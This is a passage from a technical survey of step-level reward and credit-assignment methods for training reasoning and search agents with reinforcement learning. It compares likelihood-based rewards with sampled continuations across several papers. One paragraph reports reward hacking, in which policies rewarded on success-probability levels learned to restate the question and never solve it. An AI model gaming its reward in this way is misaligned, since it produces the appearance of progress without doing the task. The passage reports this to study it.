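The reward model was also less useful once the policy had improved. Before PPO, using it to choose among 256 sampled answers gave 37.3% accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 35.1% for taking the most common answer. After PPO, using the reward model gave 41.1%, below the 42.3% for the most common answer. Peiyi Wang and colleagues suspect that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the stronger policy, and propose retraining it as the policy improves.

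### Finding the first error by binary search

Finding where a solution went wrong doesn't require labelling every step. OmegaPRM, a method from Luo and colleagues, uses binary search to find the first error in a solution with a wrong final answer. In a solution divided into 16 pieces, it first samples continuations from the end of piece 8. If any of them succeeds, the first eight pieces are presumably sound, and the next check is after piece 12. If none succeeds, the error is probably in the first half, and the next check is after piece 4. Four checks narrow the error down to one piece. With eight continuations per check, that takes 32 continuations, compared with 128 for checking every piece. The number of checks grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

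The search assumes that continuations from a sound prefix sometimes succeed and that continuations from a faulty one never do. Sampling error breaks this assumption on hard problems. If the first half is sound but its step value is only 0.02, there is an 85% chance that all eight continuations fail. The search then moves to the wrong half, and later checks cannot correct the mistake. Luo and colleagues remove questions that are too easy or too hard for the model. This should avoid many of these cases, but it leaves the reward model without labels on the hardest questions.

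OmegaPRM also saves the continuations in a tree instead of discarding them. It then runs new binary searches on wrong continuations, favouring those whose prefixes have a high success rate. These contain mistakes the model could have avoided. For the same computation, this produced 15 million labelled steps, compared with 200,000 from exhaustive labelling. Binary search over 16 pieces saves only a factor of four, so most of the 75-fold increase presumably comes from reusing continuations.

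The increase in accuracy was far smaller. Luo and colleagues report that Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on the 500-problem MATH subset, but the first figure is for one answer per problem and the second is for a weighted vote over 64 answers. An unweighted vote reached 67.2%, so the OmegaPRM reward model added 2.2 points. It added 3.5 points for Gemma 2 27B. A reward model trained on their own exhaustively collected labels added nothing for Gemini Pro and 0.5 points for Gemma 2 27B. These tests measure how well the reward models choose between answers and do not involve reinforcement learning.

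### Computing advantages during training

The training code can also sample continuations from the current policy at every update and use the results directly. *VinePPO* (2024) replaces PPO's value network, or critic, with this sampling and uses the change in estimated value, $\hat V_t-\hat V_{t-1}$, as the advantage of a reasoning step.

This is possible because the state of a written derivation is just its text, so the model can restart from any prefix without recreating anything else. The estimates also follow the policy as it changes, whereas a reward model trained beforehand becomes outdated. But a trained reward model can average out sampling errors across many similar steps, while each direct estimate depends on its own *K* continuations.

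The case for replacing the value network is that it performs poorly in practice. On several mathematical reasoning tasks, *VinePPO* was more accurate than both PPO and methods that do not credit steps separately.

The cost grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose a rollout has *T* steps of equal length and continuations keep to the same total length. The outcomes of the group already give an estimate for the question alone, and the checker gives the value at the end, so the code has to sample only from the *T* − 1 prefixes between them. This generates

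$$K\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(T-t)=\frac{K\,T(T-1)}{2}$$

additional steps. For *T* = 10 and *K* = 8, that is 360 steps, as many as 36 more rollouts. Estimating every step value in a group of eight rollouts therefore costs as much as enlarging the group to 296. Bay and Yearick's calculation puts this in perspective, since a question with a 5% success rate needs only 69 rollouts to get nearly the full GRPO update. If the only problem is that all the rollouts in a group fail, a larger group is the cheaper solution. Sampling from every prefix makes sense when the difficulty lies in telling which steps within a rollout mattered.

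### Progress under a separate prover

Lower noise is also all that the policy's own step values can contribute. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, reach this conclusion by distinguishing the policy in training, π, from a prover μ, a policy that writes continuations from π's steps. They reward a step for its progress, the change in the prover's success probability, and add this to the expected outcome reward. In the update, the tokens of step *t* then have the weight

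$$V^{\pi}_t+\alpha\,(V^{\mu}_t-V^{\mu}_{t-1})$$

where α sets the size of the progress reward. If the prover is the policy itself, this becomes

$$(1+\alpha)V^{\pi}_t-\alpha V^{\pi}_{t-1}$$

The second term depends only on the prefix before the step, so it is just a baseline, as in TIPS. The rest is the ordinary outcome update multiplied by 1 + α. The continuations change what the policy learns only if they come from a different policy.

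A much stronger model may be unable to distinguish good steps from bad ones when used as the prover. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the equations 4*x* + 3*y* = 25 and 7*x* + 6*y* = 49. One attempt starts by eliminating *y*, which is sound, and another starts by claiming that the equations imply 10*x* + 9*y* = 25, which is false. A very capable prover discards the false claim, starts again and solves the problem. Its success rate is close to 1 after either step, so neither step shows progress. A very weak prover fails after both, so again neither shows progress. A useful prover can finish from the sound step but not from the faulty one.

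One way to vary the prover's strength is to give the policy several attempts from the same prefix and count a success if any is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability *V*, at least one of *B* independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-V)^B$. The table uses invented success rates for a sound and a faulty step from the same prefix. The difference shown equals the difference between the two steps' progress rewards. On the easier question, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.60 after the sound step and 0.40 after the faulty one.

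| Attempts *B* | Hard question, after sound step | Hard question, after faulty step | Difference | Difference on an easier question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

On a hard question, giving the prover more attempts separates the two steps more clearly, until it starts to succeed after both. On an easier question, a single attempt separates them best. No single prover strength works best for every question or throughout training.

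A prover of this kind always ranks the possible next steps as the policy would, because $1-(1-V)^B$ rises with *V*. A different model may rank them differently, for example because it is good at a method the policy cannot carry out. Setlur and colleagues account for this in a theorem for an idealized setting with exact step values. Write $A^{\mu}$ and $A^{\pi}$ for the change in success probability that a step causes under each policy. After one small update, the policy's average success rate rises by at least an amount proportional to

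$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{steps}}(A^{\mu})\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\mu}A^{\pi}\big]$$

The first term is large when the prover's success depends strongly on which step the policy takes, and it is zero for a prover that always succeeds or always fails. The second term is negative when the prover tends to do better after steps that make the policy do worse. Either term can be large even if the prover is no better than the policy at solving problems.

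Experiments by Setlur and colleagues support this. They tested provers given 2 to 32 attempts, using beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on MATH, four attempts worked best at every beam size. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than a 27-billion-parameter one.

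For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict the prover's progress instead of sampling continuations at every update. Adding its predictions to outcome rewards raised the final MATH accuracy of policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters by more than 7 points. The smaller policy matched the accuracy reached with outcome rewards alone in a sixth of the training iterations. For both policies, the best prover was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The policies soon outperformed this prover, but its progress rewards continued to help. They reported that earlier reward models trained on sampled continuations had improved on outcome rewards by only one or two points.

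The sixfold saving is in training iterations and excludes data collection. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 prefixes, which comes to about six million continuations at the 20 per prefix they chose. When they varied how they divided a given budget, covering more prefixes worked better at small budgets, and sampling more continuations from each worked better at larger ones. This fits the idea that a trained model can average out some of the noise in individual labels.

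They also found a clear case where rewarding the level instead of the change fails. A strong prover still solves the problem after a step that merely restates the question, so the level after that step is close to 1. Policies trained on such levels learned to restate the question and never solved it. Rewarding the change removes this incentive because a restatement changes the level by about zero.

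Levels can mislead beam search too. In an example from the same work, one partial solution has a success probability of 0.60 and another 0.30. The next steps from the first lead to probabilities of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70, and those from the second to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25. A search that keeps the two highest levels chooses 0.70 and 0.55, although the step to 0.55 lowered the chance of success. It drops the step from 0.30 to 0.50, which is the largest improvement. Setlur and colleagues therefore add progress to the level. They don't use progress alone because a promising prefix is worth keeping even if its last step contributed little.

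### When every continuation needs its own searches

For a search agent, continuations require additional searches as well as tokens. If a rollout contains *n* searches and each continuation also ends with *n* in total, sampling *K* continuations after every search takes $K\,n(n-1)/2$ additional searches. With *K* = 8, that is 24 for the three-search river rollout and 14,160 for a rollout that uses all 60 tool calls allowed in TRACE's training. Computing the answer likelihood at every prefix requires no additional searches. Restarting from an intermediate step can also be harder than in mathematics. If a tool call changed a file or left a browser on another page, the code must restore that state before each continuation.

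Methods for search agents are therefore designed to sample less. They can train a scorer in advance, share early turns among rollouts, or use the answer likelihood to choose which prefixes to continue.

*PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) trains a scorer for steps that combine reasoning with a tool call. It defines a step's information gain as the change in success rate, measured with *M* = 8 continuations and multiplied by *M*/2, so it ranges from −4 to 4. At each point in a rollout, it pairs a next step that led to a correct answer with a random alternative and samples eight continuations from each. The step with the higher gain becomes the preferred one and the starting point for the next pair.

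This produced 2,294 pairs from 4,344 questions. At 16 continuations per pair, that is almost 37,000 continuations with live tools, not counting those for discarded pairs. Training the scorer, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, took another 16 hours on eight GPUs. The scorer writes an analysis of a step and predicts its information gain. Its reward depends on how close the prediction is and whether it scores the preferred step higher. Pairs whose measured gains differ widely get more weight, because noise is less likely to have reversed their order.

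Lee and colleagues measured that noise on 400 questions by comparing small samples with 32 continuations from the same step. The average error of the estimated success rate was 0.097 with four continuations and 0.037 with sixteen. These figures understate the error because the small samples were drawn from the same 32 continuations. The noise reversed the preferred step in only 3.6% of pairs with four continuations and 1.8% with sixteen. Deciding which of two quite different steps is better takes much less sampling than accurately measuring the gain of either.

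The choice of model for the continuations also mattered. Sampling along a rollout stops once all continuations succeed or all fail, because the next step can no longer be informative. On the same 400 questions, a 32-billion-parameter model produced 240 pairs and a 14-billion-parameter model produced 169. The stronger model was more useful here because the questions were hard enough that it did not succeed from every point in the rollout.

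Lee and colleagues used the scorer only after training, to choose the best of four proposed steps at each turn. They left its use as a reward in reinforcement learning to future work because of the computation required. For comparison, they trained a scorer called StepWiser on binary labels derived from the same continuations. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of search questions, except for Gemini, which they tested on one:

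| Agent | No scorer | Binary labels | PRInTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.5 | 31.0 | 38.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 62.9 | 62.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0 | 41.5 | 44.0 |

The larger gains come only partly from the graded scores. PRInTS also reads a running summary of the rollout instead of its full history. In an ablation with Qwen3-32B on part of the questions, replacing the summary with the full history reduced accuracy from 47.2% to 39.5%. The agent without a scorer reached 36.0%, so about two thirds of the gain depended on the summary.

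The scorer sometimes rated further searching above a correct answer. In one rollout the agent correctly guessed "mice", but the scorer gave the answer a lower score for lack of evidence, so the agent continued searching. On a harder set of questions, increasing the number of candidate steps improved results up to eight but worsened them at sixteen. With more candidates, a search that looked informative was more likely to outscore the final answer, and some rollouts reached the step limit without submitting an answer.

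### Sharing continuations in a tree

Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AT2PO*, estimate step values from the rollouts themselves instead of from separate continuations. For each question, the agent first produces ten complete rollouts. The code then selects six turns where the model was least certain of what it wrote, returns to the point before each and samples a new continuation to the end. After a second round of six, the tree contains 22 complete rollouts. Each new branch reuses the turns before it, on average about half a rollout, so the tree takes about as much computation as 16 separate rollouts. Every continuation also serves as training data, unlike continuations sampled only for an estimate.

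Each rollout's outcome reward, normalized as in GRPO, becomes the value of its last turn. The value of an earlier turn is a weighted average of the values of the turns that follow it, with more weight on those where the model was less certain. Each turn's value serves as the advantage for all tokens the model wrote in that turn.

With Qwen3-4B on questions that chain several facts, the full method reached 48.8% exact match, compared with 46.0% for GRPO with 16 separate rollouts. An ablation that added one component at a time shows where the gain came from:

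| Training method | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Random branching, GRPO update | 45.4 |
| Random branching, update limited turn by turn | 47.8 |
| Branching where the model is uncertain | 48.3 |
| Separate credit for each turn | 48.8 |

Tree sampling with the ordinary update rule was no better than separate rollouts. Most of the improvement came from the new update rule, which limits how much the probability of a whole turn can change instead of limiting each token separately. Turn-level credit added 0.48 points, about the same as the variation between seeds that IG-Search reported on similar questions.

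Zong and colleagues also tried using the change in value from one turn to the next as the advantage. Accuracy fell from 48.8% to 45.8%, whereas one would expect a rise from Setlur and colleagues' argument for rewarding progress. Zong and colleagues conclude that the value itself provides a cleaner signal for search agents.

The shape of the tree suggests a more specific reason. A turn with only one continuation has the same value as the next turn, so the change in value between them is zero. In a rollout without branches, the first turn therefore gets all the credit or blame and later turns get none, including the one in which the model answers. This must affect many turns, since only twelve branches are added per question. Using the value itself avoids the problem because every turn in an unbranched rollout then gets the same advantage as under GRPO.

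The two settings also differ less than the words "value" and "change" suggest, because normalizing the outcome rewards already subtracts the group's average. A turn's value in AT2PO is thus roughly its improvement over the question alone. Explicitly subtracting the value at the root of the tree gave 48.2%, close to the best result. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well turn-to-turn changes would work if every prefix had enough continuations to measure them.

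## Where likelihood and sampled continuations disagree

The answer likelihood measures how likely the model is to give the correct answer if it answers now, while the step value measures how often it succeeds if it continues. A good early search can therefore raise the step value substantially and leave the likelihood almost unchanged.

A short formula connects the two. Suppose the model continues from the prefix $h_t$ until it is about to answer, and call that later prefix *H*. Write $p(H)$ for the full probability of the reference answer there. If the checker accepts only the exact reference answer, a continuation that reaches *H* succeeds with probability $p(H)$, so

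$$V_t=\mathbb{E}_{H\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)}\big[p(H)\big]$$

The step value is the average likelihood of the reference answer at the points where the model's continuations stop and answer. This average covers every possible continuation, so computing it exactly is rarely possible. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026), which tracks how a model's distribution over final answers shifts as it reasons, approximates the average with 16 continuations per prefix.

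### When they agree

The two scores are equal if the model answers immediately, the checker accepts a single string, and the likelihood is the full product of the token probabilities. Scoring can then replace sampling. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) does roughly this to estimate how often a model would give each of several short answers. It computes the first token's probabilities in one pass and runs at most one teacher-forced check per candidate answer, instead of generating many responses and counting exact matches. If an answer passes the check, the method uses its first-token probability as the estimate, so the result is approximate.

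If the model can take further steps, either score can be higher. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this on 86 fixed prefixes, with six continuations per prefix in each condition. After 100 training updates, one model succeeded 34% of the time when forced to answer and 3% when forced to continue, partly because only 8% of the forced continuations produced an answer. Another model succeeded 58% of the time when forced to continue and 42% when forced to answer. The test sampled answers in both conditions, so neither the wording of a reference answer nor length normalization can explain these differences.

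A model's readiness to answer can also be temporary. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) makes models answer math word problems from partial explanations. It treats an early correct answer only as a sign that the answer is recoverable at that point, since the model may still lose the answer as it continues writing.

Even when no steps remain, the scores differ if the answer has several correct wordings, because the likelihood counts only the reference wording. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) avoids this problem by sampling *K* immediate answers from a given state of the evidence and grading each one. It then uses the success rate to train the model's confidence. This success rate would still give little credit for finding Hesse's birthplace, because the model has to answer without another search.

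Length normalization puts likelihood on a different scale from the probability of sampling the whole answer. If a reference answer has four tokens, each with probability 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.5, but the probability of producing the whole answer is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. A ten-token answer with the same token probabilities also scores 0.5, although the model would produce it only about once in a thousand attempts.

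Length normalization can change which step receives the largest reward, even though it does not change which prefix scores highest for a single question, since every prefix is scored against the same reference answer. Suppose the geometric mean of the token probabilities for a four-token answer rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to 0.9. The first step increases it by 0.4 and the second by 0.3. The probabilities of the full answer are 0.002, 0.130 and 0.656, so the second step increases the full probability about four times as much as the first.

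### A search that earns 0.01 or 0.35

In the slower river rollout, the first search finds Calw, the second returns a list of rivers, and the third finds the right one. The table adds invented success rates for a weaker agent than the one in the opening example. It also shows each search's reward if it includes all later gains in likelihood.

| Prefix ends after | $P_t$ | Change in $P_t$ | Change plus later changes | $V_t$ | Change in $V_t$ |
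|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.05 | – | – | 0.20 | – |
| Search 1: town | 0.06 | +0.01 | +0.80 | 0.55 | +0.35 |
| Search 2: list of rivers | 0.40 | +0.34 | +0.79 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| Search 3: page on Calw | 0.85 | +0.45 | +0.45 | 0.90 | +0.20 |

The first search earns a reward of 0.01 by likelihood and 0.35 by continuations, because knowing the town helps the agent only once it searches again. The second search, which brings up the Nagold, earns 0.34 by likelihood but only 0.15 by continuations, because more than half of the continuations already succeed after the first search.

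A short look-ahead only partly corrects this. With TRACE's three-call window and weights, the changes in probability give rewards of 0.23, 0.39 and 0.45, so the first search still ranks lowest. IGPO's undiscounted sum of later changes ranks it highest.

That sum works because it telescopes to the final likelihood minus a baseline that the search cannot affect. If the last measurement comes just before the answer, the final likelihood is one sample of the quantity that the step value averages. Under exact matching and with the full product of token probabilities, this look-ahead on average favours the same searches as the step value. IGPO's length and group normalization make this correspondence inexact.

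One rollout is still a noisy sample. If the third search had failed and left the likelihood at 0.40, the first search would have received a reward of 0.35 instead of 0.80 for the same query and page. Sampling several continuations from the Calw prefix averages out this noise but requires running the later searches again each time.

### Passes, tokens and tool calls

The next table compares the number of forward passes needed for one rollout, assuming 150 generated tokens per turn, a five-token answer and eight samples per prefix. Scoring existing text takes one pass over all its tokens, whereas generating text takes one pass per new token. The counts leave out the passes that read a prefix before generation starts.

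| Score and rollout length | Forward passes | Generated tokens | Extra searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood, 3 searches | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded immediate answers, 3 searches | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Full continuations, 3 searches | 7,200 | 7,200 | 24 |
| Answer likelihood, 60 searches | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded immediate answers, 60 searches | 2,440 | 2,440 | 0 |
| Full continuations, 60 searches | 2.2 million | 2.2 million | 14,160 |

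The ratio of passes overstates the difference in time, because a server generates many continuations in parallel and each likelihood pass has to read a long prefix. The measured overhead of likelihood scoring ranges from about 6% of training time for IG-Search to 22–24% for BiCAA, which is described below and scores the next action as well as the answer.

In tool environments, sampling continuations from an intermediate step also requires restoring the environment to its state at that step. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, evaluate the commands that agents issue while repairing an emulated computer network. Their data contain 31,480 turns, so sampling eight continuations from each would require about 250,000 runs, each starting from a correctly restored network. They judged this impractical, and also least informative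 for weak agents, which issue most of the harmful commands, because these agents usually fail after good commands as well as bad ones. They instead count how many repairs the network still needs, which they can do exactly because the network has a simple layout.

### Comparisons on equal terms

A fair comparison would keep the model, questions and training method the same and change only the score. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) come closest in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, though they compare labels for a process reward model instead of rewards in reinforcement learning. They labelled the steps of 80,000 solutions from Math-Shepherd's dataset in four ways, each time with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels.

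The likelihood label is the rise in the log-probability of the reference answer minus the average rise for four wrong answers. The basic continuation label is the success rate of eight continuations. Another label adds the change in a separate prover's success rate, following Setlur and colleagues. A merged label uses continuations for the first step and likelihoods for the rest. Time and tokens are relative to those for the basic continuation label.

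| Label | Time | Generated tokens | Area under ROC curve | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of continuations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.759 | 38.8 |
| Success rate plus prover's progress | 1.17 | 2.38 | 0.757 | 49.6 |
| Change in likelihood | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.765 | 58.8 |
| Merged | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.766 | 60.7 |

The saving is clear, but the difference in quality depends on the measure. The areas under the ROC curve are almost identical, and these depend only on how a reward model ranks what it scores. On PRMBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in reasoning steps, the likelihood labels lead the basic continuation labels by 20 points. Part of this lead may come from how the labels are scaled, because PRMBench requires a cut-off between good and bad steps.

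The comparison also mixes two choices, since the basic continuation label measures the level and the likelihood label measures the change. Adding the prover's progress to the continuation label raised its PRMBench score by almost 11 points, which suggests that measuring the change accounts for some of the gap. The subtraction for wrong answers may account for another part.

Lee, Hong and Lee found the likelihood labels noisy at the first steps, where the model is still far from an answer, so they added sampled continuations there. This nearly doubled the labelling time and raised the PRMBench score by 1.9 points. Missing the value of early steps therefore seems to do little harm on these mathematics problems. It could do more harm in search, where an early step may retrieve a fact that only a later query can use.

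The relation between likelihood and success may not transfer between tasks. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) finds an almost perfect correlation between log-probability and correctness on a set of mathematics problems, but a negative one on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The paper measures the probabilities of the models' own outputs, not of reference answers. It also averages the results in ten bins, which makes the correlations look stronger than they are for single outputs.

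The evidence from reinforcement learning is less direct. Wang and colleagues favor IGPO partly because, they argue, estimates from continuations vary too much unless many are sampled. The runs they describe as using the same configuration compare IGPO with outcome-only algorithms such as PPO and GRPO. Their baselines also include ReasoningRAG, a search agent from the line of work that uses sampled continuations, but they test it as a complete system, so the comparison does not isolate its step scoring.

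In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) compare other retrieval rewards, but their experiment shows what a controlled test of likelihoods against continuations would involve. They train the same model with each reward, using the same 14,000 questions, search engine and budget. They apply each reward both as a bonus for the whole rollout and as credit for the search that earned it. The best reward differs between the two, so such a test should also vary how credit is assigned.

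### Choosing which prefixes to continue

The two scores can also work together, with likelihoods deciding where continuations are worth their cost. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, introduce a method called IGRPO that grows a tree of rollouts for each question. After every search, the code computes the answer likelihood $P(h)$ of each unfinished prefix *h* and its change $\Delta P(h)$ from the previous prefix. It then samples the prefixes to continue with probabilities proportional to

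$$\exp\Big(\gamma\,\frac{P(h)+\Delta P(h)}{2}\Big)$$

where γ sets how strongly the choice favours a high score. Suppose one search has found Calw, raising the likelihood from 0.05 to 0.06, and an alternative first search has returned a list of rivers, raising it to 0.40. With γ = 1, the agent continues from the list 58% of the time and from Calw 42%. With γ = 5, the list's share is 85%. A moderate γ thus limits the damage when likelihood undervalues a useful prefix.

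Zhang, Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited continuations at each stage, the tree samples each complete rollout in proportion to its original probability multiplied by exp(γ × its summed scores), but they used only five continuations per stage. To justify the scores, they show that likelihood gains at intermediate turns were larger on average in successful rollouts than in failed ones. Question difficulty could explain part of this difference, since easy questions tend to have both higher likelihoods and more successes.

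With Qwen2.5-3B, IGRPO averaged 39.9% exact match on seven question sets, compared with 36.3% for IGPO as reproduced in the IGRPO paper. With the 7-billion-parameter model, IGRPO averaged 44.6% and IGPO 41.7%. Choosing prefixes at random gave the smaller model 35.5%, and combining random trees with IGPO's step rewards gave 35.8%. A γ of 5 did worse than a γ of 1 on most of the datasets. Scoring prefixes only by likelihood gave 39.2%, and scoring them only by the change in likelihood gave 38.8%, so the choice between the two matters less for scoring prefixes than for rewards.

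IGRPO also uses likelihood as a reward when the budget leaves a prefix unfinished. The rollout receives half the answer likelihood for the first 150 training iterations and the full likelihood for the last 50. Replacing that reward with zero lowered the average from 39.9% to 36.9%. Much of the advantage therefore depends on this reward, not only on better choices of where to continue.

IGRPO's extra computation also affects the comparison. Its training step took 443.3 seconds, 20% longer than IGPO's 368.9, and likelihood scoring took 40.3 of those seconds. Giving IGPO 20% more sampling, with six rollouts per question instead of five, raised its score from 28.1% to 30.4% on the four sets of questions that chain several facts. IGRPO scored 31.3%, so its lead was about one point when the two methods used roughly equal computation.

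### Hindsight from the next action

In *BiCAA*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) add a hindsight measure without sampling continuations. They start from the change in average log-probability, $g_t=\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}$, which they call forward solvability gain. To measure how much the search supported the agent's next action, the code computes the geometric mean probability of the next turn's text with and without the current turn in the context. The ratio of the first to the second, $u_t$, is high if the next action relied on what the current turn added.

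Dividing $u_t$ by its average over the rollout and clipping the result to between 0.5 and 1.5 gives a weight $\omega_t$. The reward is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}\omega_t\,g_t & \text{if } g_t\ge 0\\ g_t/\omega_t & \text{if } g_t<0\end{cases}$$

so strong support for the next action increases a gain and softens a penalty. In the slower river rollout, the query "river through Calw" depends on the first search. If the ratios for the three searches were 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3, the weights would be 1.33, 0.80 and 0.87, and the first search's reward would rise from 0.18 to 0.24. Because of the clipping, it could never exceed 0.27. The weight thus corrects little of the disagreement with the step value, and a search with no likelihood gain still earns zero. BiCAA gets most of its look-ahead by adding later rewards, discounted by 0.95 per turn.

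The hindsight estimate also measures something different from a step value. A page about the wrong town can strongly support the next query if the agent then searches for that town's river. Zhang recommends treating such estimates as model-dependent proxies unless researchers calibrate them by returning to the same state and trying alternatives.

The weight seems useful as a proxy for redundancy. GPT-5.6 labelled each search in 300 rollouts as useful, repeated or other. Likelihood gain alone rewards every search that raised the answer likelihood, but 34.9% of those with below-average support were repeats, compared with 13.5% of those with above-average support.

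Huang, Xu and colleagues also ran ablations under fixed settings with Qwen2.5-7B, measured by average word overlap on seven question sets:

| Step reward | Word overlap (%) |
|---|---|
| None, outcome reward only | 45.4 |
| Support for the next action only | 47.5 |
| Likelihood gain only | 49.2 |
| Both, with the support weights shuffled within each rollout | 48.5 |
| Both | 53.0 |

Shuffling the support weights removed the benefit of adding them, which indicates that they help because they match particular searches. By contrast, the comparison with other search agents, which the paper calls "descriptive", takes its baseline results from separate reports with different data and budgets. IGPO scores 45.7% in that comparison, while the ablation with likelihood gain alone, a similar reward, reached 49.2%, so a difference of 3.5 points can arise without the support weights.

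### Clarifying questions

An immediate gain can also be computed by counting facts, without using likelihood. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, train a model to ask for information missing from vague requests. They create these requests by removing details from complete ones, so the training code has a record of what is missing. For each request, a strong language model proposes questions, a simulated user replies, and the code builds a graph whose nodes are the sets of facts recovered so far. Conversations that recover the same facts in different orders reach the same node.

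Their method, DialogGRPO, gives a question that recovers *n* new facts the reward

$$r=\alpha\min(n,n_{\max})+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F^{(k)}-\lambda L^{(k)}\big)$$

The left term is the immediate gain, capped at $n_{\max}$ facts. The average on the right is the look-ahead over *K* paths sampled from the resulting node. $F^{(k)}$ measures how well the final answer covers the required information, and $L^{(k)}$ is the length of the path. A question that recovers nothing gets the average look-ahead at its node minus λ.

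If a user writes "Help me work on this article", a question about length and format might recover two facts, while asking whether to summarize or translate recovers one. Suppose later paths average 0.80 after the first question and 0.95 after the second. With α = 0.1, the rewards are 0.80 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.00 and 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.05. The second question earns the higher reward despite recovering fewer facts, because the paths that follow it score better.

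DialogGRPO uses the level of the look-ahead instead of its change, but this doesn't change how it ranks questions, because it compares only questions asked from the same node. Adding the immediate gain does affect the ranking, because a recovered fact can raise both that gain and the coverage of the final answer. The reward then counts the fact twice and favours early recovery more than the length penalty already does.

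The look-ahead takes little compute during training because it samples paths from a finished graph, without generating new text or simulating replies. But the model that proposed the questions had information about which facts were missing, and the policy in training lacks it. The look-ahead therefore estimates how well a better-informed questioner, much like the stronger provers that Setlur and colleagues studied, would do from each node. It may overrate questions that the policy cannot follow up on. The trained model recovered missing information on over 88% of vague requests, but this result is for the complete method and does not separate the effect of the look-ahead from that of the immediate gain.

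## Combining step rewards with the final-answer reward

Nearly every method so far combines step rewards with an outcome reward. Likelihood-based rewards increase when the correct answer becomes more probable, even if the model still answers incorrectly. Wang and colleagues therefore anchor training with the outcome reward, and in their ablation, training with either reward alone scored far below training with both.

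Adding the rewards changes the goal of training. If a rollout earns its outcome reward *R* plus λ times the sum of its gains, the gains telescope and the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R+\lambda\,(s_n-s_0)\big]$$

All rollouts on a question share $s_0$, so training favours those with a high $R+\lambda s_n$. Suppose one rollout answers correctly in an unusual wording, which leaves the reference answer with a likelihood of 0.001, and another raises the likelihood to 0.85 and then answers wrongly. If the scores are probabilities, the wrong rollout gets the higher total reward only if λ exceeds 1.18. If they are log-probabilities, the two scores differ by 6.7, and a λ of 0.15 is enough for the wrong rollout to come out ahead. The effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores, which is one reason to standardize the rewards before adding them.

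### How standardizing puts a price on each search

IGPO collects all the information gains in a group of rollouts, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It treats the outcome rewards the same way, with their own mean and standard deviation. The advantage of turn *t* is the sum of the standardized rewards $\tilde r_k$ from that turn to the last turn *T*, with an optional discount γ:

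$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,\tilde r_k$$

*A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes IGPO as computing one mean and one standard deviation over the pooled gains and outcome rewards. The March 2026 version of IGPO computes them separately for gains and for outcome rewards, so the description may refer to an earlier version.

Either way, subtracting a mean at every turn breaks the telescoping property. Without discounting, the standardized gains of *n* searches add up to

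$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{s_t-s_{t-1}-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{s_n-s_0-n\mu}{\sigma}$$

The number of searches now affects the total. Take a group of two rollouts on the river question, both of which answer correctly. One finds the right page with a single search, a gain of 0.80. The other needs three searches, with gains of 0.10, 0.65 and 0.05. They start and end at the same likelihood, but their totals differ:

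| Rollout | Raw total, with outcome | Separate standardization | Pooled standardization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 1.80 | +1.21 | +1.54 |
| Three searches | 1.80 | −1.21 | −1.54 |

Before dividing by σ, separate standardization subtracts 0.40 from each search's reward, while pooling subtracts 0.60 because the outcome rewards of 1 raise the mean. With separate standardization, the search that found the river in the longer rollout has a gain of 0.65 but an advantage of −0.30, because the low gain of the confirming search lowers its advantage.

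Nobody chose this penalty for searching, and it varies with the question, though some penalty might be useful. On a question where searches mostly mislead the agent, μ is negative and the penalty becomes a reward. If μ is −0.05 and σ is 0.10, every search that changes nothing adds 0.5 to the total.

Discounting also breaks the cancellation. Suppose one search raises the average log-probability from −2.0 to −1.5 and the next lowers it back to −2.0. Without discounting, the gains of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. With γ = 0.9, the fall counts for only 0.45, so the agent receives a net reward of 0.05 even though the log-probability ends where it started. Useless searches before a useful one reduce the reward by delaying the gain. Two of them reduce a gain of 0.80 to 0.65. Rewarding $\gamma s_t-s_{t-1}$, the discounted form of potential-based shaping, would make the intermediate scores cancel again. Wang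 and colleagues used no discounting in their reported experiments, so only the subtraction of the mean affects their results.

### Comparing a search with others at the same turn

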